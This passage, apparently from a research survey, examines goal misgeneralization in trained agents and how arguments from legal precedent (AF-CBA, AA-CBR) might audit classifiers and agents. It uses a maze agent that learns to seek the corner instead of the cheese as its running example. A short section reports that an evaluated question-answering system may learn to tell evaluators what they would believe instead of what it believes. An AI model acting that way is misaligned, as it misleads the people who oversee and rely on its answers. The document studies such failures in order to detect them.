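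*Precedent in English Law* (Leggatt, 2024), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, describes two approaches, one based on principles and the other on rules, that have long coexisted in English courts although they are inconsistent. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century chief justice, held that the law consists of principles that run through the cases, and that precedents illustrate them. Jeremy Bentham thought that judges simply make rules and apply them to people who could not have known them, which he compared to training a dog by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. Reinforcement learning resembles the dog training Bentham described, since the reward or penalty comes after the act and does not specify which aspect of the act earned it.

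Hart and Dworkin disagree about whether the law already contains the answer to a hard case, but neither thinks a bare list of facts and outcomes contains it. Hart's official has to make a choice, and Dworkin's judge needs a theory of why the earlier decisions were right. Similarly, an auditor of the maze agent needs to know, besides the training cases, that its makers wanted it to reach the cheese. For some tasks, even the makers lack that kind of knowledge. If they trained a robot to keep vehicles out of a park and never considered toy cars, they had no intention about toy cars that the robot could fail to learn.

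### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically for trained agents, describing an environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. Some variables are features of the world, others are the agent's decisions, and one, *U*, is the score that training maximizes. A change in circumstances, σ, alters the probabilities of some variables. In one example, an agent reports the weather from a station's measurements, and the wind gauge jams and always reads zero. A robustly capable agent does as well as possible under every such change. Once it learned of the fault, it would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

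Let *S* be the set of circumstances available in training. A policy specifies what the agent does with each input, and Opt(*U*, σ) is the set of policies with the highest expected score on *U* in circumstances σ. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between *U* and another goal *U′* if

Opt(*U*, σ) = Opt(*U′*, σ) for every σ in *S*.

The other goal, *U′*, substantially diverges from *U* if, in some circumstances, every policy that is best for *U′* does far worse on *U* than the best policy for *U*. The paper sets no figure for "far worse".

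Lemma 1 of the paper concerns a training method that may produce any agent that does as well as possible on *U* throughout *S*. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent goal *U′*, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that does as well as possible on *U′* everywhere. The two goals share their best policies within *S*, so this agent also does as well as possible on *U* there, and the method may produce it. Since *U′* diverges from *U*, the agent does very badly on *U* in some circumstances. These must lie outside *S*, so training scores cannot reveal the problem.

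In the mazes, *U* is reaching the cheese, *U′* is reaching the corner, and *S* contains only mazes with the cheese in the corner. Moving the cheese usually makes the goals diverge, but not if the cheese ends up on the only route to the corner, because then an agent heading for the corner collects it on the way.

The lemma shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. It depends mainly on the premise that training may produce *any* agent that is perfect on *S*. Real algorithms favour some solutions over others, and one with a strong enough bias towards cheese would never produce the agent that seeks the corner. But Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if it may produce either "for all the developers know", so the premise can hold simply because the developers cannot tell which agent their algorithm favours. Adding mazes with the cheese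 elsewhere would distinguish seeking cheese from seeking the corner, but the lemma would still apply to any other goal that matched the intended one on the enlarged set and differed from it elsewhere.

Training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when some training cases separate that goal from the intended one, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for training that is only approximately optimal. Suppose that a fraction α of the training mazes are separating cases, that returns range from 0 to 1, and that training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each separating maze and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at that policy. In their experiments with cheese in the corner, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced misgeneralizing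 agents until about 10% of the mazes were separating cases. In a similar game, in which the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

Friedl and colleagues apply their lemma to question-answering systems scored by an evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that gives the answer the evaluator would believe instead of the one the system itself believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then under some further conditions on the environment, every robustly capable system will reproduce the evaluator's beliefs, because this earns a higher score.

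Both papers rely on a correct goal that is well defined outside the training data, but Hart's toy car example gives reason to doubt that there is one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in mazes that separate the possible goals, but they acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in such unusual situations.

### An audit of the agent that seeks the corner

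The following audit is a constructed illustration, not an experiment. Each case is a place in a maze, and the agent either goes there or stays away. There are two factors, *cheese* and *corner*, and both favour going, because the places that earned a reward in training had both. The case base contains two precedents:

- {cheese, corner}: go
- { }: stay

The agent has learned to seek the corner. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, it goes to the corner and stays away from the cheese.

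The corner without cheese and the cheese outside the corner are both hard cases, because the case base does not force the agent either to go or to stay. For the corner without cheese, the first precedent does not force the agent to go, because that precedent also had cheese, which favoured going. The second precedent does not force it to stay, because that precedent lacked the corner, which is a factor for going. The same reasoning applies to the cheese outside the corner, with the two factors exchanged.

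The agent's decisions also do not contradict the case base. If the auditor adds them as new precedents, the decisions to go force going only at places in the corner, and the decisions to stay force staying only at places outside it. No place falls into both groups, so the enlarged case base is consistent. A consistency check would therefore pass this agent, and it would also pass an agent that seeks the cheese.

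A rule is monotone if adding a factor in favor of going never changes its result from "go" to "stay". Four monotone rules agree with the two precedents and differ from one another only in the two hard cases.

| Rule the agent may have learned | Corner without cheese | Cheese outside the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | Stay | Go |
| Go to the corner | Go | Stay |
| Go to either | Go | Go |
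| Go only where both are present | Stay | Stay |

The agent's two outputs pick out the second row, which the precedents could not do. The number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of features. If three features always occurred together in training, 18 monotone rules would fit the same two precedents, and with four features 166 would fit.

A defender of the run to the bare corner cites the first precedent. The opponent distinguishes it because that place had cheese and this one has none. The defender cannot name a compensating feature, since the new place has no factor for going that the precedent lacked. The only reply left is empty downplaying, which means assuming that a difference, here the missing cheese, does not matter. To defend staying away from the cheese, the defender cites the second precedent, where there was no cheese, and again has to assert that the cheese does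 not matter. An auditor who knows the purpose of the task will reject both assertions.

But defending an agent with the right goal requires empty downplaying just as often. When the agent goes to cheese outside the corner, its defender must assert that the cheese's location does not matter. When the agent avoids a corner without cheese, the defender must assert that being a corner does not matter. A program that counted uses of empty downplaying would therefore give both agents the same score. Only someone who knows that the cheese matters and the corner does not can tell the acceptable assertions from the suspect ones.

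The auditor could also have drafted all these arguments before the agent moved, because they depend only on the case base and the new place. The auditor learns about the agent only from its output in a separating case, and then uses the argument to turn that output into a plain statement about cheese that a person can accept or reject.

If training had included a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but too few to correct the agent, the case base would contain the precedent {cheese}: go. This precedent would require going to the cheese wherever it was, so the agent's decision to stay away would contradict the case base. An auditor might find evidence this way that was too sparse in the training data to change the agent, although a single mislabelled case could produce the same kind of contradiction and raise a false alarm.

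### The same audit with fewer factors

The result changes if the auditor's list of factors omits *corner*. The precedents then become {cheese}: go and { }: stay. The bare corner now looks like any other empty place, so the second precedent requires the agent to stay away from it, but the agent goes there. The first precedent requires the agent to go to the cheese, but it stays away. The auditor can tell from these two contradictions that something is wrong, but nothing in the description can explain them. The agent might be seeking the corner, avoiding cheese that is too far away, or failing to see the cheese.

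Without *cheese* in the case descriptions, the precedents become {corner}: go and { }: stay. The first forces the agent to go to the bare corner. Cheese outside the corner now has the same description as an empty place, so the second forces the agent to stay away from it. The agent does both, so it passes the audit with the wrong goal, and an opponent has no distinction to raise. In the same audit, an agent that seeks the cheese would be found to contradict both precedents.

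| Factors on the list | Agent goes to the bare corner | Agent stays away from the cheese | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and corner | Open | Open | Each decision assumes that cheese does not matter |
| Cheese only | Contradicts a precedent | Contradicts a precedent | Something is wrong, but the cause has no name |
| Corner only | Forced | Forced | Nothing; the wrong goal passes |

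Anyone would list the cheese as a factor in this toy example, but a relevant factor can be harder to notice in realistic cases, such as the code-checking model that Friedl and colleagues imagine. Suppose a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer cannot list the fault as a factor, so the program may have exactly the same factors as a sound one in the training data. That precedent then forces the verdict "correct", and a model that has learned to predict the engineer's opinion passes the audit. Citing precedents does not help an auditor see facts that the evaluator could not see.

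The list without *corner* illustrates a problem that Friedl and colleagues set aside. They assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables, and they call the failure of this assumption ontology mismatch. A neural network may rely on a feature that people have no word for, in which case no list they write will include it.

Adding every conceivable factor does not solve the problem either, because the case base then forces fewer decisions and the auditor has more arguments to judge. The audit therefore depends heavily on the expert or language model that supplies the factors.

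### Hypotheticals as a source of separating cases

An audit may never reach a separating case if its new inputs resemble the training cases. Researchers who know the correct rule can build a test set of separating cases in advance. Auditors who don't know the rule could construct hypothetical cases, as HYPO did to test legal arguments.

The auditor would start from a precedent, remove one factor that favoured the outcome, and run the agent on the changed case. Removing one factor from {cheese, corner} leaves either {corner} or {cheese}, and these two cases separate the goals. In practice, a single maze with the cheese moved away from the corner contains both. If the agent's decision stays the same after the removal, anyone who defends it by citing the precedent has to argue that the removed factor does not matter in the changed case. If the decision changes, the agent was responding to that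 factor or to something that changed along with it.

Removing one factor at a time from a precedent with ten favourable factors gives ten cases, compared with 1,022 that have some but not all of the factors. Testing only single removals can miss the effects of combinations. Suppose three factors favour going, and one agent goes when at least one is present, while another needs at least two. Removing any single factor leaves two in place, so both agents still go and the auditor cannot tell them apart. Starting with none of the factors and adding one at a time would separate them.

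An auditor can change a dimension's value step by step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their trained agents this way, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed while placing the cheese in 122 positions. Agents tended to succeed in more positions when they were trained with better methods or on a larger share of separating mazes. An auditor who tried only one new position could easily have misjudged an agent that succeeded in some positions and failed in others.

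All of this requires the auditor to have already named the relevant factor or dimension. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a search that does not. Their program makes random edits to mazes and keeps the mazes with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible return. When the edits could move the cheese out of the corner, training on the selected mazes prevented misgeneralization even though the original mazes included no separating case.

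This search needs a trustworthy reward in every edited maze and a good estimate of the best possible return. In a game with keys and chests, the program estimated that return from each agent's past attempts. The agents rarely did well by chance in the separating levels, so the estimates were poor, and training on the selected levels worked less well than training on random ones. Even a successful search finds only a maze in which the agent does badly. The auditor still has to work out what the agent was pursuing, and can name it in an argument from precedent only if the list of factors includes it.

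## Experiments on tabular data: justifying a classifier, or deciding, by precedent

The cheese maze needs only two or three factors, so an auditor can quickly read its whole case base. Researchers have also tried arguing from precedent on larger sets of tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature. Some use precedents to justify the output of a separate classifier. Others use the precedents to make the decision itself, so the cases an auditor reads also helped produce the output.

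### An argument game about a prediction

Prakken and Ratsma introduced a method in 2022 that later papers call a fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA). It works as a game in which a proponent defends the classifier's output for the focus case and an opponent attacks it. The method requires the training data, the classifier's output for the focus case, and the direction of each dimension.

The proponent opens by citing a best precedent, a training case that has the predicted outcome and differs minimally from the focus case. This means that no other training case with that outcome has only a proper subset of the precedent's relevant differences from the focus case.

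The opponent can distinguish the precedent by naming the dimensions on which the focus case is weaker. She can also cite a counterexample, unless it has relevant differences from the focus case and the proponent's precedent has none.

The proponent answers a distinction with compensation, arguing that the focus case makes up for its weaknesses by being stronger on other dimensions. She answers a counterexample with transformation, giving the precedent the focus case's values on the disputed dimensions. If the compensation holds, this change keeps the outcome the same and yields an imaginary precedent that nobody can distinguish from the focus case.

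A winning strategy answers every move the opponent can make and leaves her without a reply. This strategy, drawn as a tree, is the explanation the user receives.

The game is based on abstract argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. In this theory, whether an argument is acceptable depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. To find the acceptable arguments, one accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects every argument those attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. In AF-CBA, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when her opening citation belongs to the grounded extension.

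In one of Prakken and Ratsma's examples, a classifier predicts that a telephone customer will stay with the company. The game cites an earlier customer who stayed. The new customer has been a member for three months less and has paid $21 less in total. Both differences make him more likely to leave. Other differences favour the prediction that he will stay. He shares the membership with a partner, pays $7 less a month, and uses automatic bank transfers instead of mailed cheques. The program also counts the fact that he is a man, while the earlier customer was a woman, as favouring the prediction. The prediction follows if these advantages outweigh the shorter membership and the lower total. A manager can dispute that assumption, and may question why the customer's sex should matter.

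### Why the proponent always wins

No move in the game attacks a compensation or a transformation, so either one ends its line of argument in the proponent's favour. The proponent can always make one of these moves because the rules allow empty downplaying. AF-CBA can therefore justify any prediction for which the training data contain a citable case.

The proof covers three situations. If the training data force the predicted outcome and not the opposite one, the proponent cites a precedent with no relevant differences and the opponent cannot reply. If the data force both outcomes, the opponent can only cite a counterexample, which the proponent answers by transforming the precedent. If the data do not force the predicted outcome, the opponent can also distinguish the precedent. The proponent then compensates with whatever advantages the focus case has, even if it has none, and uses the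 transformed precedent against any counterexample.

The third situation includes predictions that contradict the data. Suppose the data force "leave" for a customer and the classifier's output is "stay". The proponent still wins, but only by accepting something that would make the case base inconsistent. Prakken and Ratsma concede that this is a weak justification, but defend it because it shows the user what they would have to accept along with the prediction. An auditor therefore learns nothing from the proponent's win itself, and has to look at what the proponent assumed.

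### Mushrooms, telephone customers and applicants

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three datasets. One describes edible and poisonous mushrooms, another records whether telephone customers left ("churned"), and the third records whether a master's programme would admit an applicant. They used each case in turn as the focus case and all the others as the case base.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
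|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Features | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Cases consistent with the rest | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Focus cases with a trivial explanation | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

An explanation is trivial when some precedent has no relevant differences from the focus case, so the opponent has nothing to distinguish. More than nine in ten explanations were trivial, so the part of the method most like a lawyer's argument was rarely used.

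The number of best precedents is also a problem for an auditor. The program shows one of about 80 or 100 equally good cases, so the choice is somewhat arbitrary, and another case might have raised a different doubt. The average number of best precedents fell to between 6 and 19 for the few focus cases with a non-trivial explanation.

Adding data made the cases less consistent and more of the explanations trivial. In a random sample of 500 telephone customers from the Churn data, 84.2% of the cases were consistent and 62.2% had trivial explanations. With all 7,032 customers, the figures were 48.4% and 91.5%. Each added customer can force the outcomes of others, and an exceptional one can force many of them wrongly. Prakken and Ratsma had to delete 798 customers to make the Churn data consistent, but only 26 mushrooms and 16 applicants in two other datasets.

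Empty downplaying was rare. Of 1,500 focus cases, 500 from each dataset, only one needed it whichever best precedent the proponent cited, and another 76 needed it for some of their best precedents. These low counts are less reassuring than they seem, because the basic model doesn't specify which features can compensate for which. A compensation may show only that the focus case is stronger on some other feature, perhaps that the person is a man.

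### Do the explanations reveal errors?

The most useful experiment for an auditor compared correct and incorrect predictions by real classifiers. Prakken and Ratsma used logistic regression on the Churn dataset and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the Admission dataset. They left out the mushroom dataset because several classifiers made no errors on it.

| Share of predictions with a trivial explanation | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
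|---|---|---|
| Admission | 95.1% | 68.8% |
| Churn, sample of 500 | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Churn, all customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The differences are all in the right direction, but an auditor who investigated only the predictions without a trivial explanation would miss most of the errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions about customers are wrong. At the rates for the full Churn data, she would investigate about 38 predictions and find 13 of the errors. On Admission, if 50 of 1,000 predictions were wrong, she would investigate about 62 and find 16 errors. That is far more than she would find by checking 62 at random, but it still leaves two-thirds of the errors undetected, and the rate is estimated from the few mistakes that the forest made on 500 applicants.

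Prakken and Ratsma also tried artificial errors, replacing each correct outcome with its opposite. The wrong outcome has a trivial explanation exactly when the case is inconsistent with the other cases, which works out to about 52% of cases in the full Churn data and 20% in Admission. Among the classifiers' own errors, 93.5% and 68.8% had trivial explanations. Classifiers tend to go wrong where the training data support the wrong answer, so anyone who tests an audit method on deliberately falsified outputs will overrate it.

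The logistic regression also did worse on customers whose records conflicted with others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of actual positives it found, was 0.72 for these customers and 0.89 for the rest. A warning that precedents conflict could therefore be useful even when the explanation is trivial.

All these errors were ordinary misclassifications of people much like those in the training data. If a learned rule differed from the intended one only on other kinds of people, it would produce no errors here for the method to find. Nobody knows the true rule that determines which customers leave, so the experiment also cannot show whether a classifier that predicted well had learned the right rule.

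### Conflicting precedents and predicted precedents

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, deal with conflicts by preferring precedents that the rest of the case base supports. For a precedent *c*, take all the cases at least as strong as *c* for its outcome. Let *n*ₐ be the number that received that outcome, including *c* itself, and *n*_d the number that received the opposite one. The relative authority of *c* is

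*n*ₐ / (*n*ₐ + *n*_d).

The young man whose record alone forced a prediction for about 4,000 people in the COMPAS data would score only about 0.56, because so many of them reoffended. A second measure divides *n*ₐ by the size of the case base, so a precedent with many supporting cases ranks above one with few. The harmonic mean of the two measures worked best overall.

On a sample of 6,000 COMPAS records, the total number of best precedents that forced the opposite outcome, counted over all focus cases, fell from 492,176 to zero. On US Supreme Court decisions it fell from 62,600 to 16. The average number of best precedents hardly changed on COMPAS, at about 285, and rose from 29 to 44 on the court decisions, so the choice among them remained arbitrary. Cases that agree with the majority also get more authority. If most of the people who labelled the data missed the same fault in a program,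 the one label that records it will have low authority, and the game will tend to leave out the case the auditor most needs to see.

For users who have no access to the training data, the same paper replaces the training labels with the classifier's own earlier predictions. In a test on Churn, a classifier was trained on half the customers, and the other half were added to the case base one by one, labelled with the classifier's predictions. The predicted labels produced fewer conflicts than the real ones, probably because the classifier gave exceptional customers the outcome their features suggested.

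Precedents of this kind record what the system has learned to do, whereas training labels record what its makers wanted it to learn. Once an agent that seeks the corner has run to one bare corner, that run becomes a precedent that forces the same outcome in the next such case. The argument game would then justify pursuing the wrong goal without any empty downplaying. Peters and colleagues accept that misclassifications carry over into the case base, and see it as an advantage that the justifications are closer to the classifier's behaviour. An auditor with both case bases could look for inputs on which they force different outcomes.

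### Rudin's criticism

Prakken and Ratsma admit that a justification from AF-CBA may have nothing in common with how the classifier works. This exposes the method to a criticism that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made in 2019 of all attempts to explain opaque models after the fact. As Prakken and Ratsma report her argument, a system that explains a classifier is itself a classifier, and it must be worse than the original, or people could use it instead. Because it is worse, it may draw users away from correct predictions. Rudin would have designers build models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions.

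Prakken and Ratsma reply that AF-CBA takes each of the classifier's predictions as given and works out the assumptions under which the precedents support it, so it makes no competing predictions of its own. They think that only developing and testing both approaches will show whether it is better to explain a classifier's predictions or to build understandable models instead.

The reply answers the point about competing predictions, but it does not bring the justification any closer to what the classifier computed. An auditor who suspects that the classifier learned a wrong goal needs to know what it computed. Rudin's alternative would remove the gap by using the argument from precedent itself as the classifier.

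### Letting the argument decide

Peters and colleagues tried this with AF-CBA in 2026. Their program plays the game once for each outcome and no longer allows empty downplaying. Stronger dimensions may compensate for weaker ones only if a preference relation ranks them higher. The program derives these preferences from a separate machine-learning model using SHAP scores, which divide a model's output among its input features. One set of dimensions outranks another if its total score is more than three times as large.

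A focus case has a single justification if the proponent can win for only one outcome, and a double justification if she can win for both. If she can win for both or neither, the program chooses the more common outcome in the training data.

The tests used the Admission and Churn data, COMPAS, and the Global Terrorism Dataset, where the task was to decide whether an incident was a suicide attack. The table gives average scores from cross-validation, in which each part of the data in turn serves as the test set. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so the rarer outcome counts as much as the more common one.

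| Dataset | Decision tree, macro F1 | Random forest, macro F1 | AF-CBA, macro F1 | Single justification | Double justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 86% | 12% |
| Churn | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 71% | 16% |
| Global Terrorism | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 76% | 12% |
| COMPAS | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 14% | 86% |

These results use preferences that vary with context. To find these preferences, the program learns a set of if-then rules, then computes SHAP scores separately for the cases under each rule. With one set of preferences for all cases, only 3% of COMPAS cases had a single justification and 97% had a double one.

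AF-CBA's higher scores on plain accuracy, 95% for the terrorism data and 67% for COMPAS, are close to the 94.8% and 65.6% that a program would get by always giving the more common answer. On COMPAS, the fallback rule in effect decides six cases out of seven, and the precedents decide the rest. AF-CBA also lost its lead on Admission when tested on a separate set of 100 applicants, scoring 0.71 against 0.80 for the tree and 0.77 for the forest.

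AF-CBA compares better with the other classifiers on cases with a single justification. On those COMPAS cases, it averaged 0.71, against 0.67 for the forest and 0.63 for the tree, and on Churn it scored 0.75 against the forest's 0.73. It still trailed on the terrorism data, and on the separate Admission test set it scored 0.73 against 0.82 for both the forest and the tree. The forest also scored higher on the single-justification COMPAS cases (0.67) than on the whole dataset (0.61). A single justification thus seems to mark cases that are easier for any classifier, which would make it a useful sign of when to trust a prediction. Peters and colleagues suggest using AF-CBA for these cases and another classifier for the rest.

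They also argue that the game's explanations are simpler than decision trees. Its argument trees were never more than three moves deep, while the decision tree for COMPAS reached a depth of 35 and had 1,993 endpoints. But this compares the explanation of one decision with a tree that covers every decision, and a reader needs only a single path through that tree to follow one decision. The average argument tree for COMPAS had about 72 branches, which is a lot to read for one defendant.

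Other work confirms that strict precedent is seldom the best predictor. Peters and colleagues describe a study by Nouwens and others of more than 30,000 medical assessments for Dutch driving certificates, in which ordinary case-based reasoning predicted better than models of precedential constraint alone. Precedents may suit a system that can leave a case undecided. Odekerken and Bex built one that labels web shops as fraudulent, honest or neither, and shows a human analyst the precedent that forced the label. An analyst who disagrees can correct the label and add factors to the case. This lets people repair the list of factors if they notice what is missing.

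### Cases as exceptions to a default

Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), which Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced in 2016, made predictions from the start. It represents a case as a set of features with one of two outcomes, where no feature favours either outcome. The designer picks a default outcome and attaches it to an imaginary case with no features. More specific cases act as exceptions to more general ones.

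Case *a* attacks case *b* if three conditions hold:

- their outcomes differ;
- *a* has all the features of *b* and at least one more;
- no other case with the outcome of *a* lies between them, having more features than *b* and fewer than *a*.

The new case attacks every case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes irrelevant cases from consideration. The program predicts the default outcome if the default case belongs to the grounded extension, and the other outcome if it does not.

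*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with pictures of solid shapes. The default is class 0, and the new picture shows a large cylinder, a large cube and another cube. A past case with a large cylinder belongs to class 1, so it attacks the default. Another past case has both a large cylinder and a large cube and belongs to class 0, so it attacks the class 1 case and restores the default. Two more cases are excluded because they contain a small sphere, which the new picture lacks. The prediction is class 0.

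Without the case with the cylinder and the cube, the program would predict class 1. The cited case therefore helped produce the output, so the debate explains the decision as well as justifying it. In Prakken and Ratsma's original use of AF-CBA, deleting the cited case would change the justification but not the classifier's output.

A system can decide openly by precedent and still generalize wrongly. Suppose AA-CBR has the two maze precedents, {cheese, corner}: go and { }: stay, with "stay" as the default. The first precedent applies only to places with both cheese and a corner, so the program stays away from a corner without cheese and also from cheese outside the corner. An auditor can see exactly why it misses that cheese, which is a real gain over a neural network.

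The default outcome can matter as much as the cases. In the trade-secret dispute from Prakken and Ratsma, the precedents *Deceived* and *NoMeasures* each contain a factor that the focus case lacks. AA-CBR would dismiss both, and the default would decide whether the plaintiff wins. Prakken and Ratsma object that dismissing such cases wastes information whenever people know which side a factor favours. If a side won a precedent despite a factor against it, that precedent is especially strong support for the same outcome in a case without that factor.

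The original AA-CBR accepts only yes-or-no features. To apply it to ordinary tables, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, trained a decision tree and turned each of its tests, such as "21 or younger", into a feature. With these features, AA-CBR reached 66.3% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 67.5% for the decision tree. On 2,000 simulated applications for a welfare benefit, AA-CBR scored 99.5% and the decision tree 99.6%. The argument graph for COMPAS had about 13 cases on average, while the decision trees averaged 143 nodes but varied widely in size.

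A drawback of this compactness is that, after the conversion, many defendants with different outcomes had identical features. The best remedy was to merge each such group into one case with the majority outcome, which in one comparison raised average accuracy on COMPAS from 49.1% to 64.1%. A "precedent" in such a graph may therefore represent many people, some of whom had the opposite outcome. An auditor who reads it as a single decided case will misjudge how strongly the data support it.

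### Neural versions

Recent versions of AA-CBR let a neural network learn how the cases argue. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, introduced Gradual AA-CBR, which gives every training case a starting strength between 0 and 1. Cases with different labels attack each other, cases with the same label support each other, and each link has a weight, negative for attack and positive for support. The program repeatedly updates the strength of each case *i* by the formula

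*sᵢ* ← max(0, *τᵢ* + Σⱼ *wⱼᵢ sⱼ*),

where *τᵢ* is its starting strength and *wⱼᵢ* is the weight of the link from case *j*. Each possible outcome has its own target argument, and the program predicts the outcome whose target ends up strongest. Since every step is differentiable, ordinary training can adjust the functions that supply the strengths and weights.

On the mushroom data, Gradual AA-CBR reached 98% accuracy, while AA-CBR without learning reached 48% and a neural network with no hidden layers reached 99%. For grading brain tumours (gliomas), the figures were 86%, 67% and 85%. These figures come from the best runs. Training depended heavily on the random starting weights. Gradual AA-CBR learned from only 11% of the starting points on the tumour data and 16% on a breast cancer dataset.

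In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) use deeper networks and a smaller case base, which they build by grouping similar training examples and keeping those nearest each group's centre. They report macro F1 averaged over five runs. On the tumour data, Deep Arguing scored 82.3%, an ordinary network 81.4%, and Gradual AA-CBR 34.1%. Gradual AA-CBR ran out of time on the other five tabular datasets. Arguing from cases need not reduce accuracy much, since across six tabular and three image datasets, Deep Arguing fell more than 1.3 points behind the ordinary network only once, on a chess dataset (75.9% against 82.4%).

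De Olim Gaul and colleagues provide evidence closer to goal misgeneralization. Their pictures show solid shapes, and a picture belongs to the first class if it contains both a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training and validation pictures of that class, every large cube is grey, but in the test pictures it can have any colour. The grey corresponds to the corner in the maze. A neural network first lists the objects in each picture, and AA-CBR then constructs arguments about them.

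| Model | Accuracy with the misleading colour | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Image network (ResNet18) | 59.0% | 48.7% |
| Neural network reasoning over listed objects (NS-CL) | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| AA-CBR over listed objects | 75.6% | 75.1% |

AA-CBR lost almost no accuracy when the colours changed, although the NS-CL model remained more accurate even after its large drop. The use of precedents may not be the only reason AA-CBR held up. The researchers gave the object detector labels for shape, size, colour and material. They let the program combine these into features such as "large cube" that leave colour out, and cases described only by such features cannot lead a classifier to rely on grey.

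Two other extensions change the debate's inputs. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) adds support between cases with the same outcome, which brings in cases that the original rules can leave unused. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models to extract the factors from written cases.

### What a network still hides

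When a network supplies the preferences, features or weights, an auditor can follow the argument but may still not know why its premises hold. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is still partly opaque, because its preferences come from another model's SHAP scores.

A wrong goal can enter through those preferences. Suppose the maze case base also contains {cheese}: go, from a few mazes with the cheese outside the corner, but no record of a visit to a bare corner. Suppose also that the model behind the preferences has learned to rely on the corner, so *corner* outranks *cheese*. For a bare corner, the proponent of "go" cites {cheese}: go. The opponent objects that the cheese is missing, and the proponent answers that the corner compensates for it. No argument for "stay" can win, because the bare corner has no advantage that could offset its being a corner. The run to the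 corner receives a single justification, the kind that did well in the experiments, with no empty downplaying. An auditor would have to question the ranking, which the program at least displays.

Deep Arguing leaves less to question because the graph that explains its answer is part of the computation that produced it, not a rationalization after the fact. Gould and Toni show part of the graph for a photograph it classified as a ship. Deep Arguing ruled out all but one of the trucks in the case base as irrelevant to the new photograph, but it ruled out only one of the ships, which was seen from above. However, it judges irrelevance by comparing unnamed numbers inside the network, so an auditor cannot tell from the graph whether the network responded to the shape of the hull or to the water around it.

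The graph also omits most of the training data. Only the selected examples appear as arguments, but the network that compares the photographs was trained on the whole set. It could have learned to respond to water from a thousand photographs of ships at sea, even if none of them appears in the graph.

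## Experiments in which the correct rule is known

The true rule behind real customer records is unknown, so some researchers write their own rule, generate cases from it and train a system on the cases alone. They can then test each part of the rule separately.

### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon, in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), asked whether a neural network could classify legal cases correctly, and whether anyone who examined the network would find an acceptable rationale in it. He invented a welfare benefit that covers a pensioner's costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

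- be of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men;
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have less than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there (an in-patient), or at least 50 miles away if the patient only attends for treatment (an out-patient).

The distance condition is odd as policy, but it tests whether a network can learn that the same fact counts in favor of one kind of patient and against another. Each case had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones.

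Bench-Capon trained networks on 2,400 cases, half of them granted, and the networks classified about 99% of new cases correctly. He then tested them on applicants who met every condition except possibly one. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) report in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* that the networks had learned neither the age condition nor the distance condition. When only the distance was in question, the networks granted the benefit every time.

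The way he generated the refusals explains this. For each refused applicant, the program chose one condition to fail and filled in the other features at random, so the applicant usually failed other conditions too. For example, only 6 of the 32 possible payment records contain four or more contributions. The refused applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network that had learned only four of the six conditions could still classify 98.95% of the cases correctly.

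Bench-Capon also generated refusals that failed exactly one condition ("near misses"). Networks trained on the ordinary refusals scored between 72% and 77% on a test with near misses, and those trained on near misses scored about 98%. But even these networks began to grant the benefit at about age 45 for women and 50 for men, 15 years too early in both cases.

### The replication

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, training each kind of network 50 times on freshly generated data. They also built a test set for each of the two troublesome conditions. In the age test, every applicant meets the other five conditions while age and sex vary, so a network can do well only if it has learned the age condition. The distance test works the same way. The table gives average accuracy for networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks did about as well.

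| Training data | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, ordinary refusals | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases, near misses | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, ordinary refusals | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
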